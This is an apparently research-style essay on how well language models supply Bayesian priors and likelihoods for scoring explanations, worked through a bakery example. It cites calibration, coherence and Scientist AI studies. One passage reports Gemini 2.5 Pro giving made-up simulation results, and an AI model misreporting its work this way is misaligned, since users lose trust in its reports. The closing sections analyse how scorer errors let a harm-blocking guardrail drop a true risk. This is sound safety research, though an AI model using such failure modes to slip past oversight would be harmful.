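Training after the initial stage can also change the probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and math questions (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. This is probably because miscalibration makes a model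 worse at predicting text. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its training loss, and training should make such an easy improvement.

That reasoning does not apply to training that rewards good answers, because a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best answer. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family, fine-tuning on example answers harmed calibration much less than later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

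Written reasoning also worsened calibration on math. Base models became underconfident on grade-school problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. A designer who wants calibrated string probabilities therefore has a reason to use a base model without written reasoning, even if a tuned model that reasons gives better answers.

### How closely string probability tracks plausibility

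The trivia results are among the most favorable evidence. Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 base models on ordinary sentences. They compared pairs such as a car given a parking ticket "by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and "by the brake", which is impossible. The models distinguished typical events from impossible ones fairly well. But when the possible event was unusual and the impossible word fitted the topic, as "brake" fits cars, no model did better than chance, and many did worse.

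In a separate family of models, increasing the size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters did not help. These models are small by current standards, so newer ones may do better, and the test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which lifeless things do what only living things can do. The error still matters for scoring explanations, because a true explanation may be unusual and a false one can easily use words that suit the topic.

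The two sets of results are compatible. Most texts that contain a trivia question follow it with the correct answer, so the probability that an answer appears is close to the probability that it is right. There is no similar reason for the probability of a sentence about parking tickets to match how often the event it describes happens. Explanations of new observations are more like the sentences about parking tickets, because nobody has yet written down the correct explanations.

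Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because rare events happen and a falsehood repeated a million times in the training text becomes probable. Rare events are a weak objection to a prior, since a good prior should give a lottery win a low probability even though somebody wins. Repetition is a stronger objection, because a million copies of one rumor raise a string's probability without adding evidence. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by whether it still holds when the setting changes.

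### The prior that theory asks for

Bayesian theory often uses a description-length prior, like the one in the 2025 Scientist AI paper. If L(h) is the length of explanation h in bits, then:

P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h))

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior. When data are scarce, this can change which hypothesis is more probable. The bakery's 20 batches favor the thermostat over the yeast by a factor of 1.76, or 0.8 bits. If the thermostat explanation takes one more bit to describe, its posterior falls from 0.64 to 0.47.

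A language model's probability for a string has the same form, because any probability P corresponds to a code that uses −log₂ P bits for the string. The short thermostat sentence takes 14 bits and the long one takes 26. The language model's code uses fewer bits for strings that people write often. In the prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest for Scientist AI, the bits instead describe a causal model, which is a program that specifies how each fact depends on others.

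"The oven is cursed" is short in English, but a program that predicted which batches the curse would ruin, and explained why it spared the others, would be long. Conversely, a new physical law can fit into one line of mathematics but take a page of unfamiliar prose to explain.

The two priors should agree best on well-studied subjects, because people coin short names for things they mention often, and experts tend to repeat explanations that account for a lot with few assumptions. The priors are least likely to agree on popular myths and on new explanations that nobody has written about. A system meant to make discoveries would need a good prior for these new explanations.

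This prior also depends on the language used for the descriptions, but description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. That difference matters little with enough data, but 20 batches are too few to outweigh even a few bits.

### Asking for a probability, or adding up the wordings

Wagner and Abend recommend that the model state the probability in its answer. For the biased coin, the correct answer is then "60% heads", so training the model to answer correctly does not push it to assign all its probability to heads. A related method is to ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability of "yes" as the next token. Neither method penalizes a claim for being long.

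Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they cite evidence that stated probabilities do better than string probabilities. Dixon found the reverse on financial text after grouping phrases by meaning, so the better method may depend on the model and the task.

Stated probabilities can also be incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that models break even the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. A model's stated prior may differ from the one it uses when it reasons from data. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposed checking this by inferring the prior in use from the model's predictions.

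Probabilities of truth also cause a problem for the sampler. Suppose the scorer gives every wording of both bakery explanations a prior of 0.5, and the sampler can produce ten wordings for the thermostat and five for the yeast. If it samples sentences in proportion to their scores, it will choose the thermostat explanation 78% of the time instead of 64%, because each wording counts as a separate explanation. Avoiding this requires grouping the wordings of each explanation before sampling.

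Adding up string probabilities over paraphrases removes the competition between wordings, whereas averaging their log scores, as a defense against persuasive phrasing, only estimates how a typical wording scores. But summing requires a program to decide which strings mean the same thing. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs, and Nakkiran and colleagues used another language model for most of the grouping, which adds one more learned component to the loop.

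Errors can be larger when the listed phrases cover less of the model's output. Dixon proves that if errors in grouping and scoring total 0.03, the errors in the final probabilities add up to at most 0.075 when the phrases cover 80% of the output, and at most 0.30 when they cover 20%. Even without these errors, the summed probability would measure what people write.

### Recovering a prior by repeated sampling

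Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, inferred GPT-4's priors from its behavior. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. The model sees some data and gives an explanation.
2. A program generates new data that would be typical if that explanation were true, and shows them to the model.

If the model draws each explanation from its posterior, the explanations eventually appear in proportion to its prior. Suppose a model's prior for the thermostat is 0.25 and it sees one batch per round. It names the thermostat with probability 0.258 if it named the thermostat in the previous round, and 0.247 if it named the yeast. In the long run, it therefore names the thermostat in 25% of rounds, which matches its prior.

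Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds for each task. GPT-4's prior for the bias of a coin was U-shaped, with most of its weight near 0 and 1, as in earlier experiments with people. Zhu and Griffiths then checked whether the recovered priors predicted the model's judgments about causes, and the results support the method only weakly. For causes that produce an effect, the correlation was 0.86, against 0.85 for a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, it was 0.79 against 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger than with the uniform prior.

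The method assumes that the model reasons from data as a Bayesian would, with the same likelihood as the program, and that it samples its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits the coin task to separate models that sample from models that answer deterministically. In the bakery example, a model that always gives the more probable explanation would answer yeast in every round, because one failed batch raises the probability of the thermostat explanation to only 0.33. The procedure would then estimate that explanation's prior as 0 instead of 0.25. The tasks also had numerical answers, so a version for free-form explanations would again have to group different wordings of the same explanation. Even if the method works, it recovers the model's own prior, which may be wrong.

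### From descriptions to events

In Scientist AI, the Predictor assigns probabilities to events, and each statement has its own true-or-false variable. "The thermostat is faulty" and "the oven's temperature regulator is malfunctioning" can then both have probability 0.5, because they no longer have to split a fixed total probability. A longer statement should get a lower probability only if it claims more. Paraphrases need not be overcounted either, because the Explainer only proposes statements, and how often it proposes a statement is not meant to be that statement's probability.

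Separating a claim from the fact that somebody made it also addresses the green bananas problem. A model of the world can include both the color of bananas and people's habit of not mentioning it. The Predictor must learn this mostly from records of what people said, because direct observations are scarce in many fields.

But the Predictor still receives strings, and has to learn when two of them describe the same fact. Bengio and colleagues assume it will learn this in training, since a statement it misinterprets should fit poorly with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. They suggest testing this assumption, for example by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a statement changes the Predictor's answers.

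Duplicates also appear in the prior over causal models, because many different programs can implement the same model. Bengio and colleagues allow several equivalent programs to be true at once and have the system learn which ones are equivalent.

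## How well language models estimate the probability of evidence given an explanation

Likelihoods avoid part of the wording problem that affects priors, because a scorer can compute the probability of the same observation after each of two explanations. The observation's length and rare words affect both probabilities about equally, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio. But the scorer has to infer what each explanation implies, and its estimate has to depend on the explanation rather than on what it would have predicted without one.

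### Four ways to get a likelihood

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | "The thermostat is faulty. Of the last 20 batches, 6 failed." | The product of the token probabilities in the second sentence |
| Stated number | "Suppose the thermostat is faulty. What percentage of batches will fail?" | A text such as "30%" |
| Yes-or-no probability | "Suppose the thermostat is faulty. Will the next batch fail?" | The probability of "yes" as the next token, as a share of "yes" and "no" together |
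| Right-or-wrong score | The explanation and the details of one batch | A prediction, which a program compares with the recorded result |

The token probability covers the whole observation. In these examples, the stated number and the yes-or-no probability each give a failure rate for one batch, and an ordinary program calculates the likelihood of six failures in 20 from that rate.

Token probabilities still depend somewhat on the wording of the explanation. If the observation is "the oven felt cool", the explanation "the oven runs cool" raises its probability partly by repeating "oven" and "cool", which don't appear in "the thermostat is faulty".

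Language models tend to state probabilities as round numbers, and zero is the most harmful of these. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That may be close to the true share, but it makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so no prior or later evidence can change the conclusion. Claude's posterior was 100% in all 210 sessions where it gave its likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last.

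Some designers ask models for labels instead of numbers. *BALAR* (2026), a system that chooses questions to ask a user, has the model label each possible answer likely, neutral or unlikely, then converts the labels into fixed weights. On medical cases, two models chose the same label for only 44% to 50% of the likelihood entries. Picking evenly at random among the three labels would give 33% agreement.

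Rough labels can still be useful. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models read one piece of evidence at a time and label how strongly it supported each possible outcome of a forecasting question. A program then combined the labels with a prior. All five models tested produced better forecasts this way than from a single prompt containing all the evidence, by 3.6 to 18.1 points on the main score. On a subset of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.184 to 0.088.

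Halving or doubling the strength of all the likelihoods made little difference to the forecasts' accuracy. The Brier score, an average squared error, was 0.206 at normal strength, 0.217 at half and 0.214 at double. The labels therefore seem to indicate fairly well which outcome the evidence favors, but the forecasts are a weak test of whether the likelihood ratios are the right size.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

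The Verbalized Particle Posterior of Zhang and colleagues uses the right-or-wrong score. Each explanation is a rule in plain language, such as "the label is 1 if the digits add up to an even number". A language model applies the rule to recorded examples, and a program counts how often the resulting label is right:

log P(data | z) = (number right) × log 0.95 + (number wrong) × log 0.05

Getting a prediction wrong instead of right divides the likelihood by 19, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 2.9 nats. The 0.05 is a smoothing constant that keeps a single mistake from reducing the likelihood to zero.

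The method keeps ten explanations at a time and has two versions. In VPP-MH, the language model receives an explanation's errors on ten examples and proposes a revision. The program always accepts a revision that scores at least as well as the original. It accepts a worse one with probability equal to the likelihood ratio, which is 1 in 19 for one extra error. VPP-SMC also weights the explanations by their scores on the last 40 examples and replaces low-scoring ones with altered copies of high-scoring ones.

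Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on seven small artificial tasks with 100 training examples each. The baseline revises a single explanation and accepts every revision.

| Task | Baseline | Five baseline runs combined | VPP-MH | VPP-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (squared error) | 8.68 | 4.54 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Polynomial (squared error) | 74.77 | 28.31 | 9.02 | 3.10 |
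| Sine curve (squared error) | 5.02 | 2.58 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Two separate clusters (accuracy) | 80.0% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Two circles (accuracy) | 97.5% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Even or odd digit sum (accuracy) | 87.2% | 67.2% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Contains a zero (accuracy) | 78.3% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |

On the digit-sum task, a simple vote among five runs did worse than a single run because wrong rules got more votes than the right one. Weighting the votes by likelihood fixed this. In a separate comparison on the same task, accepting every revision in VPP-MH reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 75.0%, so the likelihood accounts for much of the gain. Both versions took about three times as long as five baseline runs.

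The recorded labels provide an external check, since the language model does not decide whether its predictions were right. But the score can distinguish explanations only if they lead to different predictions. In the bakery example, most batches succeed under either the thermostat or the yeast explanation, so the best prediction for every batch is success. Both explanations then get 14 predictions right and 6 wrong, and the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 1.76. A score based on probabilities is needed to distinguish explanations that differ only in how often they predict something will happen.

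### When the stated explanation has too little effect

A language model can compute the probability of an observation from its general knowledge and make little use of the explanation in the prompt. A simple way to represent this is a weighted average:

P_scorer(x | z) = (1 − w) × P(x | z) + w × P₀(x)

Here P₀(x) is the probability the network would give the observation without any explanation, and w is the degree of neglect. Suppose the network estimates that 25% of batches fail when it is given no explanation, and w is 0.5. It outputs a failure rate of 27.5% for the thermostat instead of 30%, and 22.5% for the yeast instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio for six failures in 20 falls from 1.76 to 1.31, and with equal priors the thermostat's posterior falls from 0.64 to 0.57. If w is 1, the ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, however many batches the owner records.

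Language models are more likely to neglect the explanation when the outcome is well known. A model trained on thousands of texts about the Titanic may give its sinking a probability near one under almost any explanation, including "the ship missed the iceberg". Many of the observations that people most want explained are similarly well known.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes the problem to training on factual questions and answers, which show what happened but not what would have happened under a different premise. This can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary training text also includes fiction and thought experiments.

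Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%, and GLM-5.1 lowest, at 51.99%. They list drifting from the premise as a recurring fault. But the score also counts missing mechanisms and unsupported steps, so it doesn't measure neglect of the premise alone. The judge was also GPT-5.4, which is closely related to GPT-5.5.

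### Tests with swapped and false explanations

A more direct test is to change the explanation, keep the observation fixed, and see whether the likelihood changes as it should. Researchers already use this design to check whether models rely on a document or on memory. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) creates two copies of a passage that differ in one invented name, number or date, and asks the same question about both. It also edits passages to contradict a fact the model knows, and records whether the answer follows the passage or the model's prior knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) builds factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, so that any difference in results reflects memory rather than difficulty.

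The same designs work for likelihoods:

- **A changed number.** If the prompt states that a faulty thermostat makes 60% of batches fail instead of 30%, the likelihood of six failures in 20 should drop from 0.192 to 0.005.
- **A swapped explanation.** If "the thermostat is faulty" becomes "the delivery van has a flat tire", the likelihood should return to the value it has without any explanation.
- **A false explanation.** If the prompt states that bread bakes at room temperature, a loaf left on the counter should probably come out baked.
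- **An invented explanation.** If a made-up strain of yeast ruins 80% of batches, the model has no memories of it to fall back on.

When the correct change in log likelihood ratio is known, a tester can plot the measured change against it. The slope is 1 if the scorer makes full use of the explanation and 0 if it makes none. In the example with w = 0.5, the log ratio is 0.27 instead of 0.56, so the slope is about 0.5.

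The most relevant figures on current models come from *Latent Coherence*, which tested seven of them in October 2026. It asked for the probability of an event given a hidden fact in invented cases, for example the probability that a plant will close given that a certain newspaper is careful. Each prompt presented the hidden fact as the result of a completely reliable check, so that the model would not treat it as just a claim.

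When the prompt gave every relevant probability, the average error was 0.07 in log odds, or a factor of about 1.07 in the odds. When it used only words such as "usually", the error was 0.63, a factor of 1.9, though part of that error comes from turning words into numbers. Current models can therefore use a stated explanation well when its implications are explicit. The invented cases do not test the harder situation where the explanation conflicts with something the model has memorized.

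### Whether the probabilities fit together

Researchers can also check a likelihood without knowing the right answer, by comparing it with other probabilities from the same model. If the model's posterior differs from the one that Bayes' rule gives for its prior and likelihood, at least one of the three is wrong. *BASIL* (2025) makes this comparison with stated probabilities, in a study of models that give in to users' opinions.

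Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities to calculate how far a piece of evidence should shift the odds between two explanations, according to the model's likelihoods, and how far it did shift them. In one example, the explanations are that a speaker's favorite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is a remark about what the speaker prefers to read. They made 6,460 such comparisons, using base models with up to about 15 billion parameters.

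Across the ten tabulated models, the correlation between the two shifts ranged from 0.48 to 0.74, and larger models generally did better. The slope was only 0.30 to 0.48. At a slope of 0.4, evidence that should multiply the odds by 2.7 multiplies them by about 1.5.

The slope is low either because the models reacted too weakly to the evidence or because the token likelihoods varied for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as an odd choice of words. Neglecting the explanation would by itself push the slope above 1, because it would make the likelihood ratios too small. Imran and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they found lower slopes for less probable evidence texts, which suggests a problem with the texts. A high correlation does not show that the likelihoods are the right size, because halving every log likelihood ratio leaves the correlation unchanged.

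*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure to games where a model has to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves. In early rounds, beliefs read from inside the network followed Bayes' rule much better than the model's stated beliefs, but updating got worse as the games went on.

An earlier test checked whether a model's estimates change, on average, after it generates more data itself. Suppose a model is given the 20 batches and estimates a 26% chance that the next one will fail. If it then generates results for ten more batches and estimates again, the new estimate may differ, but the average over many such continuations should still be 26%, because the generated results add no information. This requirement is called the martingale property.

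Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether the predictions of models up to GPT-4 stay steady on average as the models generate further outcomes. Given 50 observed yes-or-no outcomes, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but their predictions drifted more often when they generated 100. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' stated probabilities often broke basic rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors.

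Newer models do much better, although the result depends on how researchers ask the questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. A Dutch book exists only if the model's probabilities are incoherent. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could usually construct one in more than half the scenarios. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B when they asked the same questions in one chat.

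A scorer that rates each explanation in a separate call should give less coherent probabilities than one that asks all the questions in one chat. But in one chat, the model may produce coherent numbers by fitting later answers to earlier ones, even when those are wrong.

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions and compared the models' beliefs about the hidden animal with those Bayes' rule implies from the models' own likelihoods. All five models diverged from Bayes' rule after a few questions when they answered without written reasoning. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions when it used written reasoning.

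*Latent Coherence* tests the calculation that Scientist AI performs when the Explainer proposes a statement. In the bakery example, that calculation gives the next batch a 26% chance of failing. If the same model answers 35% when asked directly, the gap is 0.41 in log odds. The persistent part in the following table estimates the gap that remains under rewording. It comes from a subset of questions and gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap.

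| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Their errors were still three to four times as large as their gaps, so a scorer's estimates can be much more consistent than they are accurate. Large gaps are still useful for identifying less accurate answers. For every model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had at least twice the error of answers with gaps below 0.1.

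No general rule shows which answer to trust when the direct and calculated answers disagree. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so splitting a question into explanations did not usually make these models more accurate, although LawZero would train its Predictor to make the two answers agree. More reasoning did not reliably help either. DeepSeek used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400. Rewordings that led a model to reason longer did not make its answers more coherent.

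### Explanations that are costly to work through

The 2025 Scientist AI paper describes a bias against theories that take a lot of computation to apply. This bias has much the same effect as neglect. Bengio and colleagues note that such theories are often very detailed and give high probability to only a few outcomes. A network that can't work out which outcomes those are will spread its probability too widely and give too little to what actually happened.

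Suppose a third explanation for the bakery is that the oven loses power whenever the cycles of two refrigerators and a mixer coincide. Working through the cycles minute by minute would show that this ruins exactly the six batches that failed, so the likelihood of that pattern is 1. A network that can't do the calculation may instead use its default failure rate of 25%, which gives the pattern a probability of about 1 in 230,000. Under the faulty thermostat, the probability is about 1 in 202,000. The network would therefore score the thermostat slightly higher, although the evidence favors the power cuts by a factor of about 200,000. Even with a prior a thousand times lower than the thermostat's, the power cuts should come out about 200 times more probable.

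Filbry and colleagues saw a related failure in artificial worlds where the likelihood had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Its posteriors were far from correct until the researchers let it run code. This shows that a model's estimates can be badly wrong for likelihoods that require heavy computation, but not that they are always too low, since a made-up result could err in either direction.

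The right-or-wrong score has a similar weakness. If the language model makes arithmetic mistakes when applying a true rule, the rule loses a factor of 19 for each resulting wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues name arithmetic as a limitation of their method on numerical tasks.

A description-length prior does not correct this bias, because it measures how long a theory is, not how long it takes to apply. The equations of quantum physics, for example, are short but take very long to work through. The outcome also depends on the network. A larger scorer might manage the calculation for the power cuts and rank them first, with no new evidence about the oven.

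Developers can test for this bias by scoring an explanation twice, once as stated and once with its consequences written out. In the power-cut example, the second prompt would list the batches that should fail if the explanation is true. If the second score is much higher, the first was low because the network had not worked out those consequences.

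## How small likelihood errors add up over many observations

A likelihood error that barely matters for one observation can determine the answer when there are hundreds. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of successive observations, so their logarithms add, and so do the errors in those logarithms. The effect of these errors depends mainly on whether they favor the same explanation, whatever their cause.

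### Constant and random errors

For the thermostat (A) and the yeast (B), with batch results x₁ to xₙ, the log posterior odds are:

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)]

Each batch adds one term to the sum. A failed batch adds log(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.41 nats in favor of the thermostat. A successful one adds log(0.7 / 0.8), or 0.13 nats in favor of the yeast. If the thermostat is faulty and 30% of batches fail, each batch favors the thermostat by only 0.028 nats on average. With equal priors, 60 failures in 200 batches still give odds of about 280 to 1 for the thermostat.

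Now suppose the scorer assigns a 45% failure rate to batches made with a faulty thermostat. Each failure now adds more evidence for the thermostat (0.81 nats), but each success counts 0.37 nats against it, and successes are more common. The average becomes 0.019 nats per batch against the thermostat. After 6 failures in 20 batches, the thermostat's posterior probability is 0.41 instead of 0.64, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. After 60 failures in 200, the odds are about 45 to 1 against it, and after 600 in 2,000, they are about 30 quadrillion to 1 against it.

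If each term has an average error b and an independent random error with standard deviation s, then:

total error ≈ n × b, give or take s × √n

The table compares the scorer's constant error with a random error of 0.5 nats per batch, which is ten times as large.

| Batches | Correct evidence for the thermostat | Constant error of −0.047 nats | Typical total of independent errors of 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
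| 20 | 0.6 nats | −0.9 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 200 | 5.6 nats | −9.4 nats | 7.1 nats |
| 2,000 | 56 nats | −94 nats | 22 nats |
| 20,000 | 563 nats | −943 nats | 71 nats |

The evidence outgrows the random errors after about 300 batches, but it never outgrows the constant error, because both grow in proportion to n.

The random errors are unlikely to be fully independent when one network computes every term. If their pairwise correlation is just 0.01, their typical total after 2,000 batches is 102 nats instead of 22, which is more than the evidence.

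Errors in the prior are less harmful in this respect because they don't grow with the number of observations. About 36 correctly scored batches make up for a prior that is wrong by one nat.

One very large error can do as much damage as many small ones, because the log score has no upper limit as a probability approaches zero (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). If the scorer gives an observation a probability of one in a million under the true explanation, when the correct probability is close to one, that explanation loses 13.8 nats, as much as 490 batches of correct evidence would add. The smoothing constant that Zhang and colleagues use prevents such losses.

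### Ten reports from one source

A scorer can also reach false certainty when each likelihood is correct, if it treats dependent observations as independent. Suppose ten employees report that the oven seems cool. The probability of such a report is 0.6 if the thermostat is faulty and 0.3 if the yeast is old, so one report doubles the odds of a faulty thermostat relative to old yeast. Multiplying the ratios for all ten reports raises those odds by a factor of 1,024. But if nine employees repeated what the first one told them, the ten reports together should only double the odds.

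The correct calculation uses the probability of each report given the explanation and all earlier reports. Once the first employee has spoken, the other nine would repeat the remark under either explanation, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1. Together with the six failures in 20 batches, the reports should raise the posterior probability of the thermostat explanation from 0.64 to 0.78. Counting the reports as independent raises it to 0.999.

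In practice, a scorer may not have information about which reports are copies. The next table assumes that each of the nine later reports has a fixed chance of being a copy of the first and is otherwise independent.

| Chance that a later report is a copy | Combined likelihood ratio of ten reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 |
| 10% | 277 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 2 |

Measurements can share a source. If ten batches come from one bowl of dough, bad yeast in that bowl ruins all of them, and counting them as ten independent failures exaggerates the evidence.

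### Where the posterior ends up

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its explanations gives the observations their actual probabilities. This can happen because the true explanation is missing, as damp flour was from the original list, or because it is listed but the scorer attaches the wrong predictions to it. Bayes' rule does not distinguish these cases, because it uses only the predictions.

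When a model is misspecified, the posterior generally moves towards the explanation whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the actual frequencies. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves a detailed version of this result for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the basic result to much richer models, so flexibility alone does not guarantee a true answer.

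The actual failure rate in the bakery is 30%. The divergence from that rate is 0.028 nats per batch for the yeast's 20% and 0.047 for the thermostat's supposed 45%, so the evidence favors the yeast as batches accumulate. If the scorer's rate for a faulty thermostat is between 20% and about 41%, more batches lead to near-certainty that the thermostat is at fault, even though the rate may be well off. Above about 41%, they lead to near-certainty that the yeast is at fault. Slightly increasing a moderate, harmless error can therefore reverse the conclusion.

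More data make the posterior narrower whether or not it is converging on the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example that also applies to an oven thermometer. Suppose the scorer models readings as scattered around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree, when the actual standard deviation is 3 degrees. The posterior converges on the right temperature, but its 95% intervals contain that temperature only about 49% of the time, regardless of the number of readings.

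Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior can remain spread over several explanations without converging to any fixed distribution. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate this with a fair coin and two equally wrong theories. If one theory gives heads a probability of 60% and the other 40%, chance differences between the numbers of heads and tails move the log odds up and down, typically by about 13 nats after 1,000 tosses, which means odds of several hundred thousand to 1 for one of the theories. As the tosses continue, the posterior switches infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

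### A safety bound that assumes exact likelihoods

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. Here, a theory is a complete account that gives probabilities for both observations and harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic of the plausible ones.

The simpler version applies to independent observations from an unchanging source. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the chosen theory, but the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

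The other version allows observations to depend on each other and holds at every moment. The guardrail keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves this set. The highest harm probability assigned by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true harm probability.

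Suppose a faulty thermostat carries a 1% risk of fire and old yeast carries almost none. With equal priors and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.025, so we set it to 0.02. If the thermostat is faulty and the likelihoods are exact, that explanation has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the set. With the scorer's 45% instead, its posterior is 0.022 after 200 batches, just above α. After 300 batches with 90 failures, the posterior is 0.003, so the explanation leaves the set and the guardrail no longer counts the fire risk.

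The proof shows where the guarantee fails. It tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which equals one plus the odds against that theory. Averaged over the possible results of the next batch, those odds change by this factor:

0.3 × (0.2 / 0.3) + 0.7 × (0.8 / 0.7) = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1

The actual probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, cancel against the true theory's likelihoods, so the odds against the truth do not rise on average. A standard inequality then limits the chance that they ever rise very far. With the scorer's likelihoods, the factor is:

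0.3 × (0.2 / 0.45) + 0.7 × (0.8 / 0.55) = 1.15

Nothing cancels, and the odds against the truth rise by an average of 15% per batch. A learned scorer can break several of the theorem's premises:

| Premise | How a learned scorer can break it |
|---|---|
| The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero | "The thermostat is faulty" is on the list, but with a 45% failure rate attached it is no longer the true theory |
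| The true theory's likelihoods equal the actual probabilities | An error prevents the cancellation, so the odds against the truth can rise on average |
| Each theory's probabilities for all possible results add up to one | If a rival's probabilities add up to 1.1, its odds against the truth can grow by 10% per observation, a factor of 117 after 50 |
| Each likelihood takes earlier observations into account | Scoring reports separately counts copies as new evidence |
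| The true theory's probability of harm is correct | The network may underestimate the risk of fire even when it ranks the theories correctly |

The sampler may also miss the theory that predicts harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

The 2026 specification of Scientist AI addresses the first premise by requiring the class of causal models to include a correct one. Bengio and colleagues argue that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. Both points concern only the ideal posterior, not the network's estimates of it.

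The guardrail can also reduce reward when the likelihoods are exact. The 2024 paper tested it in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the risk over the posterior.

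### Making the evidence count for less

One remedy is to let the scorer give a range of failure rates instead of a single rate. If it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely under a faulty thermostat, then 60 failures in 200 favor the thermostat by about 23 to 1, which is weaker than the correct 280 to 1 but in the same direction. However, an explanation compatible with every rate predicts very little. If the yeast explanation gets the same range, the batches provide no evidence for one over the other. Jewson adds that flexible models can be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

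Another remedy is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η below 1:

P(z | data) ∝ P(z) × P(data | z)^η

Tempering with η = 0.4 lowers the erroneous odds against the thermostat after 200 batches from 45:1 to 4.6:1, but it also lowers a correct scorer's odds for the thermostat from 280:1 to 9.5:1. A fixed power only slows the accumulation, so the erroneous odds still reach 4 million to 1 after 2,000 batches.

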